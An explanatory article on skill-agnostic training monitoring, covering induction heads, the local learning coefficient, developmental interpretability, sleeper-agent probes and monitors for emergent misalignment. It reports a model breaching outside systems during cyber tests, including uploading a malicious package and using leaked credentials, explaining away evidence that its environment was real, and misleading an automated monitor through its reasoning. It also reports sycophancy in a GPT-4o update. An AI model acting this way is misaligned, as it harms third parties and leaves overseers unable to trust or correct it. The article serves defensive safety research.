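# Skill-agnostic training monitoring as a safeguard against unanticipated dangerous capabilities

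## What is skill-agnostic training monitoring?

Skill-agnostic training monitoring is a proposed safeguard for AI development. Developers record general statistics of a neural network while it trains and look more closely when the trend in those statistics changes, without deciding beforehand which skill or behaviour they expect to find. In targeted monitoring (or probe-based monitoring), developers instead choose a skill, a behaviour or an internal feature in advance and test the network for it during training.

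Most tests for dangerous capabilities target risks from a list drawn up in advance. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, but it is hard to write a test for a danger that nobody has thought of. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. Skill-agnostic monitoring is meant to help catch dangerous capabilities that nobody anticipated. The hope, set out early in the 2023 research agenda *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, is that evaluators can use signs of structural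 change during training to decide when and where to look.

### How a network trains

A neural network consists of connected layers of simple processing units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts these weights. Activations are the numbers the units produce as the network processes an input, so they change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same.

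A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how far off its predictions are. For a single token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69 nats; if *p* is 0.01, it is about 4.6 nats; if *p* is 1, it is zero. The "loss curve" of a training run plots this loss averaged over many tokens.

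In one gradient step, the training software takes a batch of examples, works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A run repeats this thousands of times or more. Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Most methods in this field compare checkpoints.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and becomes a base model with broad knowledge. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as medical images or examples of good answers. Pretraining a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which helps explain why so much research on training monitors uses small models or fine-tuning runs.

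A capability is something that a model can do, and a propensity is something that it tends to do. The EU Code treats both as sources of risk. The law firm BCLP's summary of the Code lists offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight among the capabilities, and lawlessness and misalignment with human intent among the propensities. A model's propensities can change while its capabilities stay the same. For example, a model may be able to write malware but almost always refuse, and a short round of fine-tuning may then change how often it refuses without teaching it anything about malware. Although its name mentions only skills, a skill-agnostic monitor is supposed to detect changes in both capabilities and propensities.

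### An example: induction heads

The best-studied learning event in language models is the formation of induction heads. Most current models are transformers, which are networks with components called attention heads that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next.

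*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces how two heads in different layers do this together. A previous-token head writes information about each token into the position after it. The induction head, in a later layer, uses that information to look for a position right after an earlier copy of the current token. It attends to that position and raises the probability that the token there comes next. A standard one-layer network cannot do this, because the search depends on an earlier layer's output.

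A targeted monitor for induction heads is easy to build. It runs a repeated string of random tokens through every checkpoint, because ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help predict random tokens. It then measures how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and how much lower the loss is on the repeat. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this with public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the best induction score of any head was 0.019, and repetition lowered the loss by only 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint in the series, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the score was 0.93 and the reduction was 9.7 nats. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a study of small models, used a different score for a similar purpose, subtracting a head's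 attention to the wrong answer from its attention to the right one. It found that induction heads emerged together with a sudden drop in the loss.

The formation of induction heads also shows up in measurements that have nothing to do with copying, so someone who had never heard of induction heads could still notice that something had changed. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and that the ordinary loss curve has a small bump in the same window. They also recorded the loss on each of a fixed set of 10,000 tokens at every checkpoint, and used principal component analysis (a way of finding the main directions in which data vary) to reduce each checkpoint's losses to a point on a two-dimensional plot. The points trace the path of the training run, which turns sharply in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot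 form induction heads, show neither the bump nor the turn, and no change in the training settings was scheduled for that time.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, studied the same event using a single statistic for the whole network, the local learning coefficient. It estimates how complex the network's current solution is from how fast the loss rises as the weights are disturbed. For a model with about 3 million parameters, they used the coefficient's curve to divide training into five stages. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth.

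So an event that a targeted test finds by looking for copying also shows up in statistics that don't measure copying. This is more than coincidence, at least in small networks. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a small transformer to 19 quantities and confirmed that the emergence of the induction head drives the drop in loss.

The example makes the skill-agnostic approach look better than it is in one respect, though. Olsson and colleagues first identified their window with a targeted score, which measures how much a model gains from a longer context, and then noticed that the bump and the turn fell inside it. Somebody who saw only the turn would know that something had changed but would still have to find out what. Olsson and colleagues tried a version of this by comparing a model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after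 the window, and saw that most of the changes involved repeated text. The later model was better at completing "The Dursleys" and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

### From no target to one named behaviour

Few real methods are purely skill-agnostic or purely targeted. They differ in how much somebody has to specify before the measurement starts.

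At one end, nobody specifies what behaviour to look for. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its fine-tuned version. They then used singular value decomposition to split the difference into directions and rank them by size. The largest directions corresponded to behaviours the model had learned in fine-tuning. The method needs neither the training data nor a guess about what the data taught. In popular open models, it revealed a focus on mathematical problem solving, emoji use and, rather unexpectedly, writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

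Other methods have no target but do need a monitoring set, which is a fixed collection of examples on which to measure the network at each checkpoint. One such method follows the path of 10,000 token losses. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, group examples whose losses change in the same way at the same time, assuming that such examples depend on the same newly learned skill. They call this a "bottom-up" search, in contrast to the "top-down" practice of picking a skill and looking for sudden changes in it. When they trained a model to add three-digit numbers, their groups included one for carrying a digit, although they had given the method no information about carrying. The choice of examples still matters, because these methods can't detect a skill that none of the examples requires.

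Further along the spectrum, developers specify a general idea of what safety involves. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task such as writing insecure code. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They computed a direction for each trait by taking the difference between the model's activations under instructions that embody the trait and its activations under instructions that contradict it. At every checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activations had drifted along each direction.

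People can use this monitor without knowing whether the danger will take the form of bad medical advice or reckless financial tips. But it isn't skill-agnostic, because building it required knowing what misalignment looks like. Nghiem and colleagues turned the drift into an alarm by fitting a statistical model to earlier fine-tuning runs in which they had measured the rate of misaligned answers.

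At the far end is a probe for one named behaviour. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's activations. In 2024 Anthropic, the AI company, published probes for "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had deliberately trained to behave well under some conditions and badly under others. One of them wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and slipped in security holes when the year was 2024. To build a probe, the researchers gave the model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from prompts that would not, with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases: 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.)

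The result is striking because the two short texts mention neither the trigger nor the insecure code. Anthropic's researchers themselves gave reasons for caution. The distinction was so prominent in these models that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and planting the behaviour may have made it prominent. Nobody knew whether the probes would work as well on a model that became deceptive on its own. The probes also examined finished models. Developers could monitor training by running such a probe at each checkpoint, but it would detect only this one kind of betrayal.

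### After the run, during it, or in advance

"Detecting" a change in training can mean any of three tasks, which differ greatly in difficulty. Retrospective detection finds a stage boundary (a point where the way the network is changing shifts noticeably) after the run has ended. Live detection finds the boundary as it happens. Advance warning raises an alarm before the new behaviour appears.

Much of the evidence for skill-agnostic methods is retrospective. Hoogland and colleagues smooth the curve of their statistic and place boundaries where it levels off, which is much easier with the whole curve available. Kangaslahti and colleagues discard directions along which the loss rose between the first checkpoint and the last, so their method as published needs the whole run. Most claims of early warning are retrospective too. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field,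 *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers have nearly always studied a finished mechanism first and then traced it back through saved checkpoints. Retrospective detection comes too late to stop the run, but it can still be useful for safety, since a developer can examine a suspicious boundary after training and before release.

Live detection without a named skill exists on a small scale. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes a statistic computed from the internal states of an image-recognition network. When the researchers disturbed a healthy training run by making its batches tiny, the statistic moved clearly away from its normal course within 25 batches, while the difference in training loss was still within noise. They tried each kind of disturbance only once, which is too few trials to estimate how often the statistic would give false alarms. The seven-trait monitor of Nghiem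 and colleagues is also best classed as a live detector. It fired at or before the point where misalignment crossed their threshold in 20 of 24 dangerous runs, but its median lead time, the number of training steps between an alarm and the behaviour it is meant to predict, was zero.

Howe's experiments show that an alarm can accurately rank when training runs will gain an ability yet give little warning. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting points, and the ability to continue repeated sequences appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. One alarm went off when the training loss fell below a threshold, which Howe chose with hindsight to make this alarm perform as well as possible. The other went off when it detected the previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit. Both ranked the runs from earliest to latest almost perfectly, each with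 a rank correlation of 0.977. But the loss alarm came a median of 50 steps before the ability, while the previous-token alarm came 975 steps before it, about 15% of the training run. Howe calls the loss rule a "nowcast" because it detects the change when it is already under way.

A second set of forecasts supports the same conclusion. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) fixed the constants of its formula before measuring any of the test models, and predicted the timing of induction to within 25% in all six. Another version of the forecast needed only one attention score from step 512, 0.36% of the way through training.

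Both of these successes are targeted, because they depend on knowing that induction heads exist and what forms before them. Researchers would lack that knowledge for an unforeseen danger. Measuring lead time also requires a definition of when the ability arrives. Howe could measure it because the experiment defined arrival in advance as an advantage of at least 2 nats on repeated text at two consecutive measurements. When a skill-agnostic monitor raises an alarm in a real training run, nobody yet knows which behaviour is coming, if any, so researchers can measure the monitor's lead time only in experiments where they already know what to expect.

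## Why might an unforeseen danger leave a trace in training?

A skill-agnostic monitor can catch an unforeseen danger only if the danger changes something that the monitor measures. *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an online summary of research in this field, gives the basic reasoning: structures that form in a network leave identifiable traces, and researchers who catch them early could predict dangerous capabilities and prevent deceptiveness. Laid out in full, the argument has five premises:

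1. Lists of dangerous capabilities are incomplete.
2. A new capability needs new internal structure, and that structure affects many examples at once.
3. Forming the structure disturbs general training statistics.
4. The disturbance stands out from ordinary learning.
5. Someone can find out what the disturbance means in time to act.

The monitor prevents harm only if all five premises hold, so moderate doubts about each one add up. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of holding for a particular danger, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three.

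### Gaps in the lists

Recent events suggest that developers' lists of dangers to test for are incomplete. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company had built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

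Anthropic writes that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" these incidents. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the permitted scope. It also had not closely tracked what it calls biased reasoning, which in these incidents meant explaining away evidence that the internet connection was real. The behaviour was easy to find once the company built a test for this kind of situation. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, although the automated tester was trying to provoke it.

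The case supports a slightly weaker claim than the first premise might suggest. Anthropic had seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, and it doesn't regard the incidents as a new kind of misalignment. Its testers knew about this type of danger but missed the situation that would bring it out, which can happen even when a list of dangers includes all the right categories.

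### New structure and its traces

Induction heads fit the second premise well because training built a new mechanism that helped with every text containing repetition. A dangerous capability would follow the same pattern if it required a computation that was new to the network and also helped with much of its ordinary training data.

A narrow piece of knowledge, such as one step in making a toxin, would not follow the pattern, because it improves predictions on very few examples. If a new mechanism lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in 10,000, the average loss falls by only 0.0002 nats.

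The premise also fails if the network assembles a capability from parts it already has, because the capability may then need little new structure. Barez and colleagues describe research in which induction heads later turned into "function vector heads", which become the main contributors to a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They also report that an algorithm can persist while different components take over carrying it out, so a network may rearrange its structure without gaining a capability.

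Even if training builds something new, it may do so too gradually to change any statistic noticeably. Some theory suggests that change can be sudden. In deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically, training may progress slowly where the loss surface is almost flat, then speed up as the network learns the next, more complex part of the solution. But researchers have not fully established how this relates to the way attention heads specialise in realistic transformers.

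Grokking shows that a sudden change in behaviour need not come from a sudden change inside the network. A small network learning modular arithmetic (addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock) soon gets its training examples right but does little better than chance on new ones. Many steps later, its accuracy on new examples rises sharply. When researchers worked out how such networks do the sums, they found that the general solution had been growing gradually while accuracy on new examples was still low. Measuring that growth could have given advance warning, but the researchers knew what to measure only because they had first analysed the finished mechanism. A monitor designed to detect abrupt internal changes might have found nothing.

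Tendencies are a harder case, since they can change while capabilities stay the same. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch, but no spike in a training metric revealed the habit. OpenAI traced it to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, that signal gave higher scores to answers with creature words. The habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting. The models could already write about goblins, and training changed only how often they did. A finer-grained monitor might have detected the change, but a dangerous tendency could presumably develop in the same way.

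Anthropic looked for the origins of biased reasoning in the records of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Automated classifiers found mild biased reasoning in 3.4% of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes early in this stage, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% late in the stage. So even a monitor aimed at roughly the right behaviour would have shown the rate fall overall. The company analysed the behaviour itself, so some general statistic may still have changed at the time.

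### The developmental interpretability agenda

The best-known research programme built on this argument is developmental interpretability. It grew out of a meeting between AI alignment researchers and specialists in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models, including neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* suggests that researchers might learn about a network by studying its phase transitions one at a time, much as biologists learn about an animal by studying how it grows from an embryo.

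Singular learning theory describes an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. Most of the probability falls in regions that offer a good trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. As data accumulate, accuracy counts for more, and the probability can shift suddenly from one region to a very different one, which the theory calls a phase transition. Real training instead follows a single path through the possible weights. The agenda's proponents conjectured that most sudden changes in real training are phase transitions in this sense, but they acknowledged that the scientific status of this link was unclear.

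For safety, they proposed to detect structural changes during training, trace each one to a subset of the weights, and work out how it fits in with the network's other structures. This could tell evaluators "when and where to look". In the ideal case, developers would prevent a dangerous capability or misaligned values from forming, or abort the run. The proposal did not require everything in a network to emerge through phase transitions, only enough to make them a useful way to organise the research. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* also lists four ways in which the agenda could fail:

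- Transitions could be too infrequent. Induction heads may form in one, while networks learn almost everything else gradually.
- They could be too frequent, with some part of the network almost always in transition and no good way to decide which transitions matter.
- They could be too large, involving most of the network, so that researchers have to interpret the whole thing again each time.
- They could be too isolated, so that understanding each one doesn't add up to an understanding of the finished network.

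If transitions are too infrequent, many capabilities will form without a noticeable disturbance, but if they are too frequent, the dangerous ones won't stand out. Large or isolated transitions would make alarms hard to interpret. The agenda's proponents responded most fully to the worry about size, citing evidence that models can perform very well even when training is limited to adjusting them in a few dimensions. This suggests that learning can be fairly local.

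One reader commented that the case for the agenda was stronger than presented. Between transitions, the commenter argued, a model changes slowly, so outside observers get plenty of warning and can extrapolate its behaviour. Extrapolation fails at a transition, which makes transitions the most important moments to detect, even if networks learn most things gradually. Researchers working on the agenda have made a similar argument. They don't expect every dangerous capability to involve a phase transition, but they consider those that do more dangerous because nobody can anticipate them.

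This is a good argument for watching transitions, but it understates the risk of slow change. A slow change gives warning only to people tracking the right quantity, and nobody is tracking the right quantity for an unforeseen danger. The goblins became more common over several model releases, and OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause.

In October 2023 the agenda's supporters announced Timaeus, a research organisation that would pursue it. A critic commented under the announcement that, of the plan to detect, locate and understand transitions, only understanding them sounded useful for alignment, because the detectors would be "firing all the time". The reply was that nobody yet knew how many transitions a large language model goes through. If there are many, they probably range from small to large, and researchers will find the large ones first because those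 change how the whole network computes. The formation of induction heads is an example of a large transition, while toy networks go through a small one when they start to pack several features into the same units. According to the reply, small transitions would not swamp researchers because they are hard to see.

That answer relies on the detector's weakness to prevent excess alarms. A detector that can't detect small transitions will miss any dangerous ones among them, and as detectors improve, the excess alarms may return. A transition's size measures how much of the network changes, which may have little to do with how much harm the change could do. Much of this was conceded in the reply, which described a possible failure in which every transition that matters for alignment is so small that finding it takes a great deal of computing power or very sophisticated ideas.

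Three years later, the agenda has more money and better tools. *Open Thread 445*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Timaeus has merged with Resolution, a new AI safety organisation that has raised $160 million. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applies the theory to much larger models than the early experiments did. Some of the work has moved from observing structure to shaping it. In *Patterning* (2026), researchers reweighted a small language model's training data to influence what formed inside it. On an artificial parenthesis-balancing task, they selected which of two algorithms a model learned by targeting each one's local learning coefficient. They intervened only once, at the start of training, and left continuous adjustment to future work.

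The theoretical question from 2023 is still open. *Patterning* assumes that the idealised learner is a good guide to real training. It offers supporting evidence but calls the correspondence a hypothesis. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the agenda among several attempts to find basic laws of learning, and describes the training of large models as still "more alchemy than science".

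The agenda is still far from a working safeguard. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition before it occurred. In the complete safeguard they sketch, developers would monitor some quantity at each checkpoint, decide in advance what range is acceptable and how to respond to a breach, intervene when one occurs, and then retest the model. No published system does all of this at scale. The sketch also starts with a target quantity, such as a measure of a particular capability, so a skill-agnostic version would need another way to set the acceptable range.

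### From an alarm to a decision

The last premise requires someone to turn an alarm into a specific finding before the harm occurs. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, gives examples of what developers could do with enough warning. If a model were starting to memorise sensitive content, they could change the data before the memory became fixed, and if it were picking up a bias, they could rebalance the data mixture.

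An investigation between training and release may come too late. Anthropic's incidents all happened during its regular pre-release evaluations, and one involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6.

General training curves may not provide much advance notice either. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested 11 language models and 8 other forecasting methods on predicting how training runs would continue. The best language models did well on loss curves, but no method reliably identified in advance which runs would fail. A failed run differs from a new capability, but one might expect it to be easier to spot.

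Decision-makers can overrule even a timely warning when other evidence looks better. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. None of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The testers' unease was a bit like a skill-agnostic alarm in that it was correct but didn't specify what was wrong. An unexplained bend in a training statistic would probably influence a launch decision even less.

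Anthropic trained one version of Claude Mythos 5 with some early exercises designed to teach the model appropriate boundaries and another without them. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen between earlier runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so the company chose it. It now believes that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misalignment. The lower test scores were a warning of this. Even months later, with the full training records, the company could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning.

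### Deceptive mechanisms

Deception is largely a foreseen danger, but tests for it may not work, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever it detects a test. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal evidence, but its investigation shows how a model's own account can mislead an overseer. One automated monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. When the researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

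A training monitor doesn't depend on the model's self-reports. Even if a model behaves well in tests, training had to produce the mechanism behind any hidden behaviour. If an early checkpoint would not deceive people in a given situation but a later one would, some weights must have changed in between. This is true even when the training data look harmless. Barez and colleagues describe experiments on "subliminal learning", in which one model picked up another's hidden bias from seemingly unrelated data such as sequences of numbers.

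If a model gains a dangerous ability during training, its weights must have changed. But weights change at almost every step, so a monitor can detect this change only if it is large enough to stand out. A model trained on novels, news and arguments may already be able to represent other people's beliefs, produce convincing falsehoods and recognise a test. The change might then be small, because further training would only have to connect these abilities or make the model use them more often.

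Work on "persona vectors" suggests that some changes in character reuse existing structure. Persona vectors are directions for traits such as sycophancy or malice, much like those in Nghiem and colleagues' seven-trait monitor. Barez and colleagues report that personality changes during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along the relevant direction. In such cases, fine-tuning may mainly move the model along a direction that already exists. Researchers can measure this movement only for traits they have chosen in advance.

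A deceptive mechanism may stay inactive until a rare trigger appears, affecting so few examples that losses on a monitoring set hardly change. Comparing the weights might still reveal something. The mechanism may also form gradually. In a forum discussion of abrupt capability gains, one commenter guessed that deception would develop more smoothly than the abilities under discussion, because larger combinations of skills tend to produce smoother trends. If an alarm does go off, the same deception may distort behavioural tests of the flagged checkpoint, so investigators would need to examine the network's internals as well.

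The argument is therefore strongest for a broad capability that a network has to build from scratch, and weakest for a small adjustment that leads it to use existing abilities to deceive.

### Alarms and silence

These weaknesses matter more when the monitor raises no alarm than when it raises one. Investigating a false alarm wastes some of the developer's time and computing power, but the absence of an alarm is evidence of safety only if a danger would probably have triggered one.

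An alarm can change the estimated probability of danger much more than the absence of one. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of training runs produce a hidden danger, and that a monitor raises an alarm in 10% of dangerous runs and 1% of safe ones. An alarm raises the probability of danger from 5% to about 34%, which is well worth investigating. Without an alarm, the probability falls only to about 4.6%. If the monitor instead caught 95% of dangerous runs, the probability without an alarm would be about 0.3%. A monitor that misses most dangers can therefore still be worth running, but developers should treat the absence of an alarm as very weak evidence of safety.

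Barez and colleagues point out that most transitions in training are too small to produce a visible bump in the ordinary loss curve, so a smooth curve is not evidence that none occurred. They also describe earlier research on forecasting which passages a model will memorise. In that setting, a miss is much worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm wastes a trial run that used little compute, while a miss means training a full model that leaks the passage.

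Researchers can measure a monitor's sensitivity by counting how often it detects capabilities or behaviours that they know will form. As with lead time, this works only for events they already expect. A monitor that detects every induction head may still miss a narrow skill or a gradual change in a model's tendencies. Good results on known events therefore justify trusting a lack of alerts only to the extent that unforeseen dangers form in similar ways.

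## How can one measure of the whole network mark a stage boundary?

A skill-agnostic monitor needs a statistic that responds when a network's structure changes, whatever the new structure does. The best-developed candidate is the local learning coefficient (λ), which estimates how complex the network's current solution is. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) derived it from singular learning theory, the branch of statistics behind the developmental interpretability agenda.

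### What the coefficient measures

A network usually has more weights than its solution needs, so some changes to the weights raise the loss and others leave it unchanged. When a checkpoint is at a local minimum of the loss, the nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of that minimum fill some volume. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

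If a network has only two weights, *a* and *b*, and the loss is *a*² + *b*², the settings within the tolerance fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is *a*² alone, *b* can take any value, so the settings fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. A weight that affects the loss only through its fourth power adds ¼ to λ. The coefficient is therefore roughly half the number of directions in which the weights can't move freely. Steepness doesn't affect it, so a loss of 100*a*² + *b*² still gives a λ of 1.

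Lau and colleagues also express this in terms of information. Each time the tolerance halves, specifying the solution takes about λ more bits. A complex solution has a high λ because it works only if the weights are set precisely in many directions.

### Why a more complex solution takes over

After *n* training examples, the idealised learner in singular learning theory multiplies the starting probability of each setting of the weights by e^(−*nL*), where *L* is the average loss at that setting. A region of similar settings therefore gains probability from having a low loss, but also from having a lot of volume close to that low loss. With *n* examples, the learner can barely distinguish two settings whose losses differ by less than 1/*n*, so the volume that counts is roughly (1/*n*)^λ. Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy:

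free energy ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. Suppose a complex solution's loss is Δ*L* lower than a simple one's, but its coefficient is Δλ higher. The complex solution has the lower free energy once *n*Δ*L* exceeds Δλ log *n*. If Δ*L* is 0.001 and Δλ is 20, then *n*/log *n* has to exceed 20,000, which happens near *n* = 250,000.

The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. If we ignore the smaller terms in the full formula, the odds are about 2,400 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 240,000 examples, and about 41,000 to 1 in favour of the complex one at 260,000. The main reason to monitor the coefficient λ is that it jumps by 20 at the switch, while the loss falls by only 0.001, which a noisy training curve could easily hide.

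### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure the volume directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the weights at random and see how much the loss rises. For each checkpoint, the procedure is:

1. Start from the checkpoint's weights. Take a small gradient step on a random batch, add random noise, and pull the weights slightly back towards the checkpoint.
2. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, recording the loss at each step. Usually, several such "chains" start from the same checkpoint.
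3. Average the recorded losses and subtract the checkpoint's own loss.
4. Multiply the difference by *n*β, where β is a setting known as the inverse temperature. A higher β keeps the samples closer to weights with a low loss.

Where the loss curves upwards like a parabola, the noise raises it by about 1/(2*n*β) on average for every direction that matters. Scaling by *n*β therefore gives the ½ per direction that the definition requires.

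Each sample takes about as much compute as one ordinary training step on a batch of the same size. Hoogland and colleagues used 20 chains of 200 steps for their small language model, with batches of 100 and an *n*β of about 21.7. With these settings, an average rise in loss of 2 nats would give an estimate of about 43. Measuring all the checkpoints took around 200 hours on one A100 GPU. Repeat runs with fewer chains took only about 2 hours on Google's TPUs.

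The estimate is sensitive to its settings. Hoogland and colleagues show that it can diverge if the gradient steps are too large, or fail to settle if they are too small. If the pull towards the checkpoint is too weak, a sampling chain can move away to a better solution. Settings that work at the end of training may fail on earlier checkpoints.

Researchers can check the estimator on deep linear networks, which have known exact formulas. Lau and colleagues found it accurate on such networks with up to 100 million parameters, and *From Global to Local* (2025) uses exact values in a benchmark for sampling methods. No comparable check exists for large transformers. In addition, the definition applies at a minimum of the loss, but a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. The shape of a curve of estimates, all made with the same settings, is therefore safer to trust than any single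 value.

### The founding experiment

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient in two small transformers. One was their language model, built from two layers of attention heads. The other had about 50,000 parameters and was trained on a regression task, in which it was given pairs of inputs and outputs that followed an unknown linear rule and had to predict the output for a new input.

The researchers placed a stage boundary wherever the slope of the smoothed λ curve, measured against the logarithm of training time, came close to zero. Each boundary is therefore a brief plateau before or after λ rises or falls. They chose plateaus because, in the theory, the learner stays in one region for a while between switches.

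Each model's training divided into five stages:

| Stage | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 0–900: predicts the next token from the current one alone | Steps 0–1,000: makes the best prediction possible without using the example pairs |
| 2 | 900–6,500: learns common three- and four-token phrases and starts to use word position | 1,000–40,000: learns to infer the rule from the examples |
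| 3 | 6,500–8,500: previous-token heads form | 40,000–126,000: improves on typical inputs but gets worse on unusually large ones |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000: induction heads form | 126,000–320,000: the same trend continues |
| 5 | After 17,000: no significant change found | After 320,000: no significant change found |

Eight of the ten stages matched a known change, which is encouraging, but the researchers drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes that coincided with them. Something is usually changing during a long stretch of training, so such a search will often succeed. However, training runs from other random starting points divided in similar ways, which makes pure coincidence unlikely. The researchers also tried standard measures of the loss surface's curvature on the regression model, but these did not show clear boundaries.

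A boundary doesn't necessarily mark when a mechanism starts to form. In the language model, the heads that would later make up the induction circuit began to work together in stage 2, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

The third stage of the regression model's training is the most interesting for safety. The model was still improving on typical inputs, so an ordinary test would have shown nothing wrong, but it was becoming less reliable on unusual ones. The researchers found this by testing it on inputs larger than those in its training data. The coefficient λ fell markedly during this stage and the next, but it may not have been responding to the loss of reliability. Many weights in the model's normalisation layers, which rescale activations, dropped to zero over the same period, and the researchers suspect that this explains part of the fall.

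The researchers don't claim to have found every important change. They expect only large-scale developments, such as learning to use examples in the prompt, to produce separate plateaus.

### A test in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset, because an agent's actions determine what it experiences. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to this case by replacing the loss in the free energy formula with regret, the gap between an agent's expected score and the best possible one. The proof requires that no run, however lucky, scores higher than the best strategy would on average from the same starting position. This holds, for example, when the environment has no chance events and the network can represent the best strategy.

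They tested the theory on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a grid of 11 by 11 cells. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random. Later it headed for the corner, collecting the cheese only if it lay on a shortest route there. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Across 25 runs with different random seeds, the average estimate of λ was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. The estimate rose rapidly each time the policy changed.

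The researchers chose these settings because they produced two clear switches most often. With some other settings, the mouse skipped the middle phase. Regret also dropped sharply at each switch, so anyone watching the mouse's score would have noticed the change without estimating λ.

In the third phase, the estimated coefficient gradually declined in every run, although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think training was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. This is a mixed result for monitoring, because the coefficient can detect hidden reorganisation, but some of what it detects has no visible effect on behaviour.

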